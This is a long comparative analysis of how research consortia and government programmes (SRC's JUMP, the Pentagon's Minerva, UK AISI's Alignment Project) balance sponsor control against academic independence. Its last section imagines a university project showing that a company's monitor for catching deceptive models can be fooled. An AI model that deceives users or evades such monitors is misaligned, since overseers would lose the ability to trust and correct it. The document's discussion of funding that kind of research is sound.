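The longer companies had to wait for a benefit, the smaller the share of the cost they would pay. In 2011 they covered almost the whole cost of Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) research that they expected to use within three to five years, 50 to 60 per cent when the wait was five to ten years, and only 15 to 30 per cent when it was longer. SRC thought that companies would probably not join the longest-term programme if it cost them more, and would not take it seriously if it cost them nothing.

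The Focus Center Research Program, the programme with the five-to-ten-year wait, began in 1998 with DARPA's support (DARPA, 2021). STARnet, the Joint University Microelectronics Program (JUMP) and JUMP 2.0 followed. Most of the figures below come from *JUMP 2.0 Overview* by SRC's president, Younkin (2023). The numbers of universities and students for JUMP 2.0 run to February 2026 and come from the Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0*. The student figure counts "research scholars", who may include some researchers who already have doctorates.

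| | STARnet | JUMP | JUMP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2013 | 2018 | 2023 |
| Budget | $202 million | $208 million | $245 million |
| Centres | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Universities | 51 | 35 | 50 |
| Students | 1,218 | 1,593 | 1,368 so far |

DARPA expected to provide about 40 per cent of JUMP's money and the companies to provide about 60 per cent, according to DARPA's *U.S. Electronics Innovation Leaps Forward Via Joint University Microelectronics Program* (2018). The companies included Intel, IBM, Samsung and the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. If the eleven companies that DARPA named had split their share equally, each would have paid about $2.3 million a year for rights to the results of a programme costing about $42 million a year. Such a good bargain helps to explain why rivals keep joining.

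The JUMP 2.0 budget averages about $1 million a year for each of fifty universities. An AI Forge team can get more than that for its twelve months, but a JUMP 2.0 centre can run for five years, so a professor there can take on a doctoral student and expect to fund most of the degree.

Some universities add their own money. Williams reported in *JUMP 2.0 Consortium Targets Innovations in Microelectronics* that a group of ten universities would help to bring a San Diego centre's funding from a $35 million grant to $50.5 million, and that Cornell would put $7 million into its own centre. SRC told NIST that outside support should be a secondary consideration in selection, but such support still gives rich universities an advantage unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

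### How members choose the questions and the centres

SRC starts from a written list of research needs, which its members agree on and update. It long relied on a technology roadmap that more than a thousand experts from companies, universities and governments revised every year. SRC compared the research spending needed to meet the roadmap's targets with what companies and governments spent, and used the roadmap to plan its calls for proposals. For its longest-range programme, the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, SRC and NSF held workshops between 2003 and 2005 with people from industry, universities and government. These and other industry workshops produced thirteen research directions. Academics therefore had an acknowledged part in setting the agenda, unlike in AI Forge, but the companies still decided which parts to fund.

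The roadmap ended in 2016. SRC and DARPA drew on SRC's plan for the decade and DARPA's electronics programme to choose seven themes for the JUMP 2.0 call for proposals. DARPA said that it and the companies would settle the final themes after seeing the proposals.

The Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0) Research Announcement* (2021) gave this timetable:

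1. SRC published the call on 22 December 2021 and held a workshop for applicants a month later.
2. University teams sent in six-page outlines by 7 March 2022.
3. The companies and DARPA reviewed the outlines, and by 25 April invited the best teams to write full proposals, with advice on how to strengthen them.
4. Full proposals were due on 22 June.
5. The Governing Council was to choose the centres by 23 August, and work would start on 1 January 2023.

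The call also ranked its criteria, putting scientific merit first and novelty second, ahead of the research's value to the sponsors. A scientifically stronger proposal should therefore beat one that is more useful to the companies, but people from the companies and DARPA evaluated the proposals. Applicants had ten days to object in writing to how their proposal was evaluated.

SRC also tried to stop the same professors from winning every time. At least a quarter of the faculty in each proposal had to be new to SRC funding, and at least a quarter had to be early in their careers. Researchers without connections could submit a two-page idea, and if the sponsors liked it, SRC would pass their names to teams writing full proposals. This approach is more open to outsiders than AI Forge's limit of one abstract per university, though they still need the sponsors to like the idea and a centre director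 to adopt it.

In its advice to NIST, the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) recommended giving each paying member one vote and aiming for full consensus on every winning proposal. Consensus keeps rivals together because no company has to pay for research it thinks will mainly help another, but it also gives any member a good chance of blocking a project. SRC says a consortium needs an impartial non-profit to manage competing interests, but it also encourages companies to lend the consortium their experts as programme managers. The non-profit's independence protects the companies from one another more than it protects academics from the companies.

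### Company liaisons and annual reviews

The companies stay involved after the awards. DARPA's *JUMP 2.0* describes the agency, SRC and more than a dozen companies as joint managers of the research. Much of the daily contact is through liaisons, employees of member companies who sign up to follow particular projects. They comment on the work, pass results to their own engineers and sometimes obtain samples or laboratory time that a university could not get by itself. In February 2026 JUMP 2.0 had 307 liaisons for 160 faculty members, or about two each.

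Liaisons also mentor students, and the Semiconductor Research Corporation's *SRC Liaison Program* says that they frequently sit on a student's thesis or final examination committee. A student can learn a lot from someone who makes chips, but the liaison's employer has helped to choose the research, has free use of the results and may offer the student a job.

Researchers present their results to the sponsors at an annual review, where the company experts then meet separately to agree on their feedback. DARPA assigns a programme manager to each JUMP 2.0 centre. The managers attend the reviews and look for ideas that could become new DARPA programmes.

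Sponsors can change what their money funds in several ways. In the nanoelectronics programme, individual projects lasted three years and SRC started six each year, so sponsors could redirect a third of that spending annually without stopping anyone's work early. Professors running the programme's larger centres could drop projects and start others as results came in, but they shared these decisions with company and government representatives on the centre's executive committee. At a checkpoint after two and a half years, sponsors may redirect the research at JUMP 2.0 centres without holding a new competition. Sponsors can also add money. During JUMP, SRC released $26 million for 24 new projects at existing centres.

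Researchers typically get a multi-year contract whose initial funding lasts only twelve months, according to the Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Research Funding Opportunities*. This makes a long award less secure than it sounds, because sponsors who dislike a project's direction can act without waiting five years.

### What members get from patents and papers

The university owns what its researchers invent. Every SRC member gets a free, non-exclusive licence to use it, and SRC may negotiate for an exclusive one. If the members think an invention is worth patenting, SRC pays the patent costs. If they don't, the university may apply for a patent itself. These terms prevent one company from buying up the results of research that all of them funded.

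Professors have more reason to worry about their earlier inventions. In July 2023 MIT's *SRC Guidance to Faculty Considering Applying for SRC Funding* warned that new contract terms could give members rights to work funded by others, if they needed it to use the SRC results. If a professor failed to declare such an invention before the contract started, members would get a free licence to it. For inventions that became relevant later, the licence fee was $10,000. MIT urged its faculty to propose only projects that needed none of their existing inventions, so the terms may keep useful inventions out of SRC research.

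The same contract required researchers to send SRC every paper, poster or set of slides at least 60 days before making it public. SRC could delay publication by a further 30 days if it needed to remove confidential information or file a patent application. These terms are fairly good because they limit both the reasons for delay and its length, but the wait is still long for a student with a conference deadline. Adam Knapp, who managed the programme at SRC, told Williams that research, data and code were available to sponsors before publication.

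Patents probably delayed few papers, because STARnet produced 6,808 publications and only 180 patent applications. Patents also may not be the main reason companies join.

### What the research produced

The graduates may be worth more to members than the patents. SRC called hiring its students "in some sense the most effective form of technology transfer", and it tells members' hiring managers which students are about to finish. In 2011 it reported that about two-thirds of its students went to a member company or into academia, but it did not say how many went to each. Some who became academics later received SRC money.

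An NSF-funded study of the nanoelectronics programme, summarised in the grants database Grantome, drew on SRC's archives and 38 interviews. The researchers found that a small amount of money had a large influence on academic work. Companies and universities compared experimental devices using common tests, company liaisons promoted promising devices inside their own firms, and centre directors helped scientists doing more basic work to meet industry's goals. This is good evidence of steering, but a single case study cannot show what the same scientists would have discovered without it.

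Other evaluations leave the same gap. The National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) found very little research on the effects of even SEMATECH, a better-known chip consortium that started in 1987. One study of SEMATECH's projects did not try to estimate their return to society. Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D* criticised the lack of systematic evaluation of federal policy on research partnerships. Companies have kept paying SRC for more than forty years, so they presumably value what they get, but there is less evidence of its value to taxpayers.

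### Did the agenda narrow?

Critics of company-led research expect it to drift towards whatever members can sell soon. SEMATECH's record gives this view some support. According to Grantome, it worked mainly on problems one to three years away and failed early on as a model for long-term research among rivals. The sponsors of SRC's programmes with DARPA intended to look further ahead, expecting results in five to ten years from the Focus Center Research Program and in eight to twelve from JUMP 2.0. But a project with a distant goal can still spend its first three years on a member's current problem. In JUMP, four of the six centres worked on applications that DARPA wanted ready for transfer to industry and the military within five years.

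SRC argues that long awards leave room for basic work. A three-year award covers most of a student's doctoral training, and a centre funded for five years can survive an idea that fails. SRC also argues that professors need enough autonomy to try many different paths, and it kept some nanoelectronics projects small so that it could afford ideas it called "wild". This defence is convincing for methods but less so for goals, because each JUMP 2.0 centre has to set technical targets by which the sponsors evaluate it. A professor may try several ways to build a faster wireless link but would have trouble using the money to show that a faster link is unnecessary.

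The nanoelectronics programme is better evidence of open-mindedness. Chipmakers set it up in 2005 to find a replacement for the transistor technology their business depended on, and success could have made much of their expertise obsolete. They had good reason to take that risk, because experts expected the old technology to reach its physical limits by 2020 and every member would have had a licence to whatever replaced it.

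### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

Some of SRC's methods would work well in AI safety. A company liaison could arrange access to large AI models for academics. Sixty days' notice would give a company time to fix a dangerous flaw before attackers read about it. SRC already funds some research close to AI safety. According to DARPA (2023), Georgia Tech leads a JUMP 2.0 centre on AI systems, and the centre's aims include robust and explainable algorithms. Chip companies can support this work because it would improve their products.

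SRC's member companies also lose little from most negative results. If an experimental transistor performs badly, every member learns to avoid it, and none loses a sale because none was selling it. But an AI company may lose a contract to another member if a safety researcher finds that its model deceives users. The nearest equivalent in the chip industry would be a security flaw in a processor already on sale, and SRC's rules do not seem to have been written for that case.

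Several of those rules would become dangerous in a safety consortium. A company could use the search for consensus to block a test of its model. It could claim that the model's failure rate was confidential and insist on removing it from a paper. Its employee could sit on the examination committee of the student who had measured that rate. SRC also warned NIST that companies in some industries, including software, may want exclusive rights even to early university research. AI companies might therefore be reluctant to share the useful results as well.

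A safety consortium would also find it harder to keep its members. A chip company that leaves SRC gives up early results, future free licences and help recruiting students. An AI company that left a safety consortium could still read the published findings, and it might benefit if research on its model stopped. A safety consortium that relied on companies for 60 per cent of its budget, as JUMP did, could lose most of its money if its research exposed problems in their models.

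## The Minerva Research Initiative: does review by an academic agency protect independence?

The companies and officials who pay for SRC's research also choose the winning proposals. In 2008 American anthropologists asked the US Defense Department to avoid this arrangement in its new social science programme, the Minerva Research Initiative, by having a civilian agency with experience of academic peer review run the awards. The department shared one round of grants with NSF and ran the rest of the programme itself.

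### Why anthropologists objected

Robert Gates, then defense secretary, announced Minerva in April 2008. He thought the government had made too many mistakes because it did not understand the countries it was dealing with, and he wanted universities to study them. In his speech, which the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020) quotes at length, he promised "complete openness and rigid adherence to academic freedom and integrity". He ruled out any "sensitive but unclassified" restrictions and said he wanted a range of views, including criticism of the department. AI Forge's sponsors have published no promise as clear as this.

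Social scientists had reasons to be wary anyway. In 1964 the US Army began Project Camelot, a large academic study of what causes revolutions in developing countries and how governments might prevent them. An anthropologist who approached Chilean academics about it concealed the Army's role. When the academics found out in 1965, it caused a diplomatic dispute, and the defense secretary cancelled the project. The affair also hurt researchers who had never taken the Army's money. Anthropologists depend on the trust of the people they study, who can't easily tell which American visitors work for the military.

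Camelot's question of how to prevent revolutions was also based on the assumption that somebody ought to prevent them, and a better panel of reviewers would not have removed that assumption.

The American Anthropological Association (2008) supported Minerva's aim of using social science to reduce armed conflict. But in May 2008 its president, Setha Low, wrote to the White House budget office to object to how the Pentagon planned to run the programme. She argued that NSF, the National Institutes of Health or the National Endowment for the Humanities would run it better, because they had spent decades building networks of respected reviewers. According to Savage Minds' *AAA Conference Call on Minerva* (2008), the letter called for outside organisations to take over the programme's management, a much bigger change than adding a few academics to a Pentagon panel.

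Other anthropologists had a more basic objection. The Network of Concerned Anthropologists feared that dependence on Pentagon money would make universities an "instrument rather than a critic of war-making", according to OB Rag's *Military's Social Science Grants Raise Alarm* (2008). In a press report reprinted by Music and Culture (2008), Hugh Gusterson, one of the network's founders, said he was happy for many researchers to study why terrorists want to kill Americans. But he doubted the Pentagon would find the best people or a broad spectrum of opinion.

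NSF could answer Low's objection by running a fair competition, but it could do little about the Network's objection because the money would still come from the Pentagon.

### Two routes to a grant

Later in 2008 the department signed an agreement with NSF to support social science with possible military uses. The department also began making awards on its own. The National Academies describe both routes.

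| | The department's own route | The joint route with NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the 2008 call | $50 million over five years | $8 million |
| Who wrote the topics | Policy and research officials in the defense secretary's office | The two agencies together |
| Who reviewed | Officials led; panels typically included some outside academics | Panels under NSF's procedures; both agencies helped to choose the members |
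| Who made the final choice | Defence officials | The two agencies together |
| First awards | One grant of about $20 million in 2008, and a few more in 2009 | 18 grants in 2010 |
| What happened next | Regular calls until 2025 | Ended after one round |

The joint route had only about 14 per cent of the money advertised in the two calls. It also gave NSF less control than Low had wanted, because the department helped to write the call and choose the winners. A critical essay published by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American non-profit, pointed out that the Pentagon could choose some members of NSF's review panels. Gustaaf Houtman, the editor of the journal *Anthropology Today*, said that the review was still not independent, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers fear Pentagon will infiltrate anthropology*.

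NSF's involvement still offered some protection. Its panels consist mainly of academics, and a defence official who wanted to reject a well-reviewed proposal would have had to persuade NSF. The department's first grant went to one large project on terrorism, which met a need the department already had. NSF's round made 18 grants, averaging about $440,000 each if it used the full $8 million. Small grants are less efficient to run, but 18 teams are more likely than one to produce disagreement, both among researchers and with the sponsor.

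The joint route ended because the agencies' ways of awarding and managing grants proved too hard to combine. The National Academies mention no dispute over a particular researcher or finding. The end of the joint route left no part of Minerva in which an academic agency had a say in the awards.

Academics continued to advise on applications made through the department's own route. By 2018 applicants could send in a short white paper first, and the department received 192 white papers and 52 full proposals that year. A programme manager from the Air Force, Army or Navy then recruited four or five reviewers for each panel, including at least one member of the department's staff. The panel ranked the proposals, and officials made the final decisions. The National Academies found that the department had no written account of this process beyond its calls for proposals. This would have made it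 hard for a rejected applicant to show that officials had departed from their usual practice.

### What reviewers could not change

Reviewers can only compare the proposals they receive. Suppose a funder requests proposals on why young men join militant groups. A panel of excellent academics will pick the most rigorous study of recruitment. It can't pick a study of whether American troops should be in the region at all if nobody has proposed one, and few people will write a long application on a question the funder hasn't asked.

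Officials set Minerva's research questions both before and after 2017. Until then, the defence secretary's policy and research offices chose the topics. Minerva said on its website in 2014 that every spring it asked defence and national security officials to edit the existing topics and suggest further questions. From 2017, programme managers in the military services proposed the topics and refined them with the secretary's office. This change moved influence from the secretary's offices to the services' managers, who were much happier with the new process, but it gave universities no new role.

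The department's topics were broad and fairly stable from year to year, and researchers could propose something that was not on the list. But in the 2018 call, relevance to the department's interests counted as much as scientific merit, so an unlisted topic probably started at a disadvantage. Reviewers were supposed to consider policy relevance only after merit, to choose between equally good proposals. Some of the department's staff told the National Academies that relevance had at times tipped the decision, and some blamed this for scientifically weak projects. If they were right, steering sometimes lowered the quality of the research the department funded, even when nobody interfered with the results.

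Of 41 Minerva grantees who also had experience of NSF grants, 54 per cent were more satisfied with Minerva's selection of important topics than with NSF's, and 10 per cent were less satisfied. But these grantees had found a topic that suited them and won money to study it. The survey did not include scholars who found nothing on Minerva's list worth studying and so did not apply.

National security experts suggested to the National Academies that the department could survey a wide community of researchers and policy makers about priorities, as some scientific fields do every ten years. Such a survey would have dealt with the choice of topics more directly than adding another academic to a review panel.

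### What the evaluation measured

The department commissioned the National Academies' evaluation in 2017, after nearly a decade of grants. The National Academies' *Overview of the Committee's Information-Gathering Activities* describes the methods. The committee's staff interviewed 14 current and former defence officials. The committee sent a survey to the lead researchers on all 102 grants it could identify, and 76 completed it. It sent another to 222 university research administrators, and 88 completed that one. The department had no central list of its grants, and the committee could get a progress or final report for only about half of them, so it had to ask the researchers what they had published.

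The answers reflected well on Minerva. The 57 researchers who listed publications or presentations reported 152 peer-reviewed articles, a median of two each. Of the 138 articles whose journals the committee could rank, 46 per cent appeared in journals near the top of their fields on both measures it used. The typical article was cited 1.9 times as often as the average for its subject, according to the National Academies.

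It is harder to say how much of this was due to Minerva. The committee could not find a valid comparison group, and it noted that research with grant money may attract more citations than research without it. Some of the winners would also have published good work with other funding. Citations are also a poor measure of independence, since a paper can be influential without containing anything unwelcome to its sponsor.

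The survey had no question about whether an official had tried to change, delay or suppress a finding, so grantees could raise such a problem only in their answers to open questions. The National Academies reported that, when answering an open question about the difficulties of research relevant to national security, about 1 per cent, or one person, mentioned politicisation, and 22 per cent said there were no difficulties. This is mildly reassuring, but 38 per cent had received further Minerva money for follow-on work, and others presumably hoped to, so some had a reason to be tactful.

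One of the sponsor's controls was ethics review, which twelve per cent of grantees named as a difficulty. Researchers who study people need approval from an ethics board, and some military services required approval from their own board as well as the university's. The Air Force released no money until its requirements were met. These requirements gave the sponsor a way to hold up a project after an academic panel had approved it, though there is no evidence that officials used them to obstruct anyone.

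For much of Minerva's first decade, the main risk to an awkward finding was probably that nobody in the Pentagon would read it, because the department made little use of the research it funded. Minerva researchers did brief military commands, the White House national security adviser and the UN Security Council, and officials told the committee that some briefings had influenced policy. About two-thirds of grantees said the programme had increased their contact with defence staff. But the National Academies found that the department had done little to spread the results systematically, and that officials looking for an expert had to rely on word of mouth.

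Few grantees reported problems because of where their money came from. Twelve per cent mentioned criticism from academic colleagues, and 7 per cent said that people they wanted to study were reluctant to work with an American or a Pentagon grantee. Eleven per cent of administrators agreed that most people at their university had unfavourable views of national security research. The committee concluded that such concerns were not pervasive, though they might still influence younger scholars.

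The survey of grantees left out everyone who had refused to apply. About half of the 102 lead researchers were political scientists, and only six came from a group of smaller fields that included anthropology, demography, criminology and geography. Anthropologists may have stayed away, or the department may have preferred other subjects. Either way, anthropologists, who had objected most loudly in 2008, had little part in the research.

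### The case for Minerva

Supporters thought these shortcomings were reasons to improve the programme. Minerva paid for open research on questions that mattered to national security, and it accepted researchers of any nationality. According to the National Academies, it let researchers pursue the questions and analyses they considered important. It also put social scientists in contact with military officers. In 2020 Sara Mitchell, a political scientist, told Inside Higher Ed that Minerva had greatly increased funding for social science on security.

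Critics quoted by the same publication still worried about the Pentagon's role in shaping what social scientists study. *As The War On Terror Winds Down, The Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (Brumfiel, 2020) reports that others thought Minerva had never quite delivered, though some feared losing one of the few programmes through which the Pentagon asked outsiders big questions. Concern about the military's influence is a reason for more academic control, whereas doubts about Minerva's usefulness would lead officials to want more control for themselves.

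I think the supporters had the better argument on research quality and the critics on the agenda.

### From one threatened closure to another

Minerva's grants made its sponsors look more reliable than they were. The Army withdrew from new awards in October 2018, after years in which the military services had felt they had too little say. In early 2020 the White House proposed to end the programme and 23 projects already under way, Inside Higher Ed reported. But Congress decides what the government spends, and three members introduced a bill that would have required the Defense Department to keep Minerva, according to Vote Smart's *Reps Lipinski, McKinley and Langevin Introduce Bi-Partisan Legislation*. By July the programme looked likely to survive, according to Social Science Space's *Minerva Initiative Seems Likely to Avoid Untimely Death* (2020), and it did.

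Minerva ended abruptly five years later. The Department of Defense had set a deadline of 28 February 2025 for full applications to a new round. News of the cuts broke on 2 March. The following Friday, the Pentagon announced that it was scrapping its entire social science portfolio to "ensure fiscal responsibility and prioritize mission-critical activities", as SOTTVI's *Pentagon abruptly ends all funding for social science research* reported. Future research would have to help develop and field advanced military capabilities. The department said it still recognised the value of academic research, according to Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025).

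The decision halted more than 90 studies, on subjects including climate change, violent extremism and disinformation. That figure covers all of the Pentagon's social science, not just Minerva. Minerva's website, which held reports on finished and current projects, also went offline, according to Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*. *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again* (Evans, 2025), written in April by one of the affected researchers, described the programme as "shuttered in its entirety" and argued for its revival.

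The financial reason is weak. Minerva usually cost $20 million to $22 million a year, about one dollar in every four thousand of the $85 billion the military spent on research and development in 2009. The argument about priorities is more serious. A defence department may reasonably prefer weapons research to social science, but it also needs to know which conflicts the weapons are for. Jason Lyall, a political scientist, called the decision "short-sighted and harmful to U.S. national security".

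Closing a whole programme is normally steering, since it stops projects whether or not their findings would flatter the funder. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made this case less clear when he wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap". Ending the climate studies was capture if officials did not want anyone to test that view, but steering if they wanted the money for weapons. The official reasons are too general to show which motive they had.

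### Interference and cancellation

Minerva gave researchers a fair amount of protection against the sponsor changing their findings, through Gates's promise of openness and its use of grants to universities. It gave them very little protection against losing their funding before the work was finished. A doctoral student two years into a project could write whatever she liked about the Pentagon and still lose her salary because the Pentagon no longer wanted to fund social science.

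Peer review can keep officials from picking only the researchers they like, but it offers no protection after a panel has made its choice, because reviewers have no power over next year's budget. Minerva depended on political support to survive, and the National Academies had advised its managers to cultivate more supporters among the department's leaders. This was sensible advice, but a programme that needs its leaders' goodwill also has a reason to avoid annoying them. Money paid in full at the start, or held by a body the department could not instruct, would have protected the students better.

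NSF, the agency Low preferred, might not have saved them either. It had cancelled more than 400 of its own active awards by late April 2025, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025).

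## Two British designs: the Alignment Project's coalition and ARIA's single director

Minerva's critics wanted a second agency between the Pentagon and the universities. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund for AI safety research, involves many more organisations, with sixteen sponsors from government, business and charity. Four of them are companies that sell AI or the computing it runs on: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). By contrast, a single programme director sets the direction of Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and can change it within days.

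### What the sponsors contribute

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. In February 2026 the department announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that OpenAI, Microsoft and several others had joined and that the fund had grown to £27 million.

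The sponsors have published only some of their contributions. The figures below come from the department and from CIFAR (2025), the charity that handles the Canadian institute's money. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Anthropic as a supplier of computing power.

| Sponsor | Joined | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | July 2025 | Runs the fund, pays for some projects and lends its scientists |
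| AWS | July 2025 | Up to £5 million of cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing (amount unknown) |
| Canadian institute | July 2025 | Up to $1 million, for Canadian research only |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Amount unknown |
| Private investors | Various dates | Money for start-ups in exchange for shares |

OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. If that total includes AWS's credits at face value, the two companies together supply up to 39 per cent. The chip companies in JUMP paid about 60 per cent, so the Alignment Project could survive the loss of its corporate funders more easily than JUMP could have, but it would still have to shrink.

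A board of seven experts advises the project. Schmidt Sciences (2025), a charity that sponsors it, said the board would "guide the strategy and vision". Several members have ties to sponsors or grant recipients. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board, a role that the department's list of members omits. Schmidt Sciences has funded Kolter and another member, Yoshua Bengio. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, won one of the first grants.

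Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and a board without such people would know much less about alignment. The published selection steps give the board no vote on individual grants, and UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. But the Alignment Project could easily publish each member's interests and name anyone who recused themselves when LawZero's proposal came up.

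### An agenda with a preference

UK AISI built its research agenda around two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security, even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It divided these into more specific questions for each discipline, ordered roughly from theory to experiment, so that an economist or a cognitive scientist can go straight to the relevant part.

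Some parts are much more detailed than others. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, posted on a forum for alignment researchers, the institute explained that many questions concern scalable oversight and debate because its teams and their collaborators had worked on those subjects. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Debate is one method of doing this, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person or a weaker system judges.

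The institute warned applicants not to treat the extra detail as a sign of importance. The detail may still draw applicants to those problems, because it is easier to write a convincing proposal on a problem that the funder has already divided into parts. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want other ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Anthropic also sponsors the project, and a Google DeepMind scientist and Redwood's chief executive sit on its advisory board.

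The Alignment Project still steers research much less than AI Forge, where every proposal must answer one of the sponsors' challenges. It accepts proposals on topics outside its list if they address either of the two main questions, and it also accepts work on policy and international relations. Someone who thinks the whole field has neglected an important problem can at least submit a proposal about it.

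### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applying was easy at first. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the team would deliver and 200 on the budget, and a list of five earlier pieces of work. A university could submit any number of different proposals, and researchers could apply from any country.

UK AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's scientists, whom it calls Research Sponsors, judged the outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five. UK AISI had scheduled the results for about a week after the deadline, so its scientists would have had to judge more than 100 outlines a day unless they started before the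 deadline.

They shortlisted 101 teams, each of which then had three or four weeks to develop a full proposal with help from a Research Sponsor. A separate panel assessed the proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. The scientists who had helped the applicants could not sit on the panel, a sensible rule because they might have favoured those applicants' proposals.

The separate panel therefore saw only about one application in eight, and 60 of the 101 teams it considered won a grant. The largest cut came earlier, when UK AISI's staff read outlines of a page or two. An unorthodox proposal was most likely to fail at this stage, where applicants had the least room to explain it. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so they could not tell whether reviewers had found a flaw in the method or simply disliked the question.

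The winners came from eight countries and from fields including mathematics, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million. If all £27 million went to 60 projects, the average was £450,000 per project, including any computing.

UK AISI described three of the projects in its announcement. LawZero is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives affect AI systems, which, unlike people, can be designed to forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new training method. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions current methods will produce. The Stanford method should follow a known probability distribution, which might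 let researchers steer a model away from a dangerous solution.

All three projects could fail completely, and two of them bring in people from outside computer science. A cautious committee would not choose them. If the coalition avoids any research, it is more likely to avoid work that would embarrass a member than work that might fail.

### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the department promised a second round for the summer. UK AISI later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The first round awarded over £27 million, according to the website, so the money may have run out.

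Most of the 60 teams' projects should last between six and twenty-four months, and the fund will pay for a doctoral student only while the project runs, not for a full four-year degree. A team that publishes an unwelcome result may never find out whether the coalition would have funded it again.

UK AISI's other grants for academics have been smaller. It ran its first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, with one of Britain's research councils, as UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) shows. The scheme funded research on how AI could disrupt hospitals, financial markets and other parts of society. It attracted over 300 applications and made 20 awards of up to £200,000, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Just under 7 per cent of applications succeeded, close to the Alignment Project's 7.5 per cent.

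The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as the misuse of AI and attacks on its safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, one aim of the fund is to support research that fits the institute's "strategic focus areas". The institute's scientists also help shortlisted teams improve their proposals to this fund. A university group working on AI security may therefore have UK AISI as its funder, adviser and possible future employer at once.

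### What the companies can influence

In a statement quoted by Business Today (2026), OpenAI said its money does not "influence the existing process" for selecting projects. This is believable for the first round, because UK AISI planned to finish choosing projects by November 2025, three months before OpenAI's contribution became public. OpenAI also argued that outside researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, which is a good reason for a company to pay for research it does not control.

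The rules are less reassuring than OpenAI's promise. Under the application guidance, each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and AWS were already members when UK AISI wrote that sentence. UK AISI did not say which funders would do this, what their criteria were or how much their scores would count. A company could do something harmless, such as check whether a team needed the computing it had asked for, but the wording would also let it mark down a proposal to attack its own model.

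The published rules give companies no general right to see results early. UK AISI's scientists take part in the regular calls and receive the progress reports, and the institute would need a reason to pass on what it learned. Researchers own their inventions, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence that it can extend to others. It could let a sponsor use a team's software, though usually only after the work was complete.

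Publication terms are the weakest part of the design, because a university researcher may not know in advance which sponsor to ask about publishing. UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that whether they needed approval to publish would depend on the project and the funder. It expected standard grant rules to apply to most academic work and stricter terms to apply to start-ups with private investors. It advised applicants to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results.

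The funding agreement is usually not negotiable, so a university can do little about a bad clause. Payment comes monthly in arrears and depends on progress reports. On a twelve-month grant of £450,000, the university would spend about £37,500 each month before getting it back. This protects taxpayers from paying for work that nobody does, but a team that quarrels with its funder halfway through the grant still has half its money to collect.

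### A proposal to break a sponsor's method

Suppose a university team wants to show that a monitoring method Anthropic relies on to catch its models deceiving people can be fooled. The project would be in scope, because UK AISI accepts work on new threats if it is relevant and potentially useful. But the fund is mainly for "mitigations", or ways to reduce a risk. The team would therefore have a better chance if it offered to fix the monitor as well as break it, even if the fix took half the budget and the important finding was that the monitor could be fooled.

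UK AISI's scientists would read the outline first. They would have little reason to protect Anthropic, since their institute exists partly to find flaws of this kind. If the team were shortlisted, a government expert would then help it make its attack on a sponsor's method more convincing, which is help that few critics of a large company get.

Anthropic might then score the full proposal. Whether it gets funded depends on how the sponsors pay. Suppose each of the four companies would object to one proposal in ten, independently of the others. If any of them could block a project, about a third of proposals would fail for that reason (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent). Only one in ten thousand would fail if a project needed just one willing company.

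The coalition seems closer to the second arrangement. UK AISI recommends different lengths for projects it pays for directly, the Canadian money is for Canadian research, and a university signs its agreement with "the funder(s)", which may mean one sponsor or several. If Anthropic objected to a project, UK AISI could probably fund it alone, so a low score from Anthropic would do little harm unless the selection board averaged it with the others.

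Access would be harder to arrange. The team could use AWS credits to run an open-weight model and build an imitation of the monitor. Anthropic could reply that the imitation differs from its real system, and the team could not disprove this without Anthropic's help. The application rules do not oblige a company to provide that help or prevent it from withdrawing access later.

The team would also need to publish its results. If UK AISI paid for the work, ordinary grant terms would probably apply and the paper would be published. If Anthropic contributed computing under its own terms, publication would depend on those terms. Two additions to the standard agreement would resolve most of these problems. One would bar sponsors from scoring proposals that test their own products, and the other would allow every academic team to publish after a short check for dangerous details.

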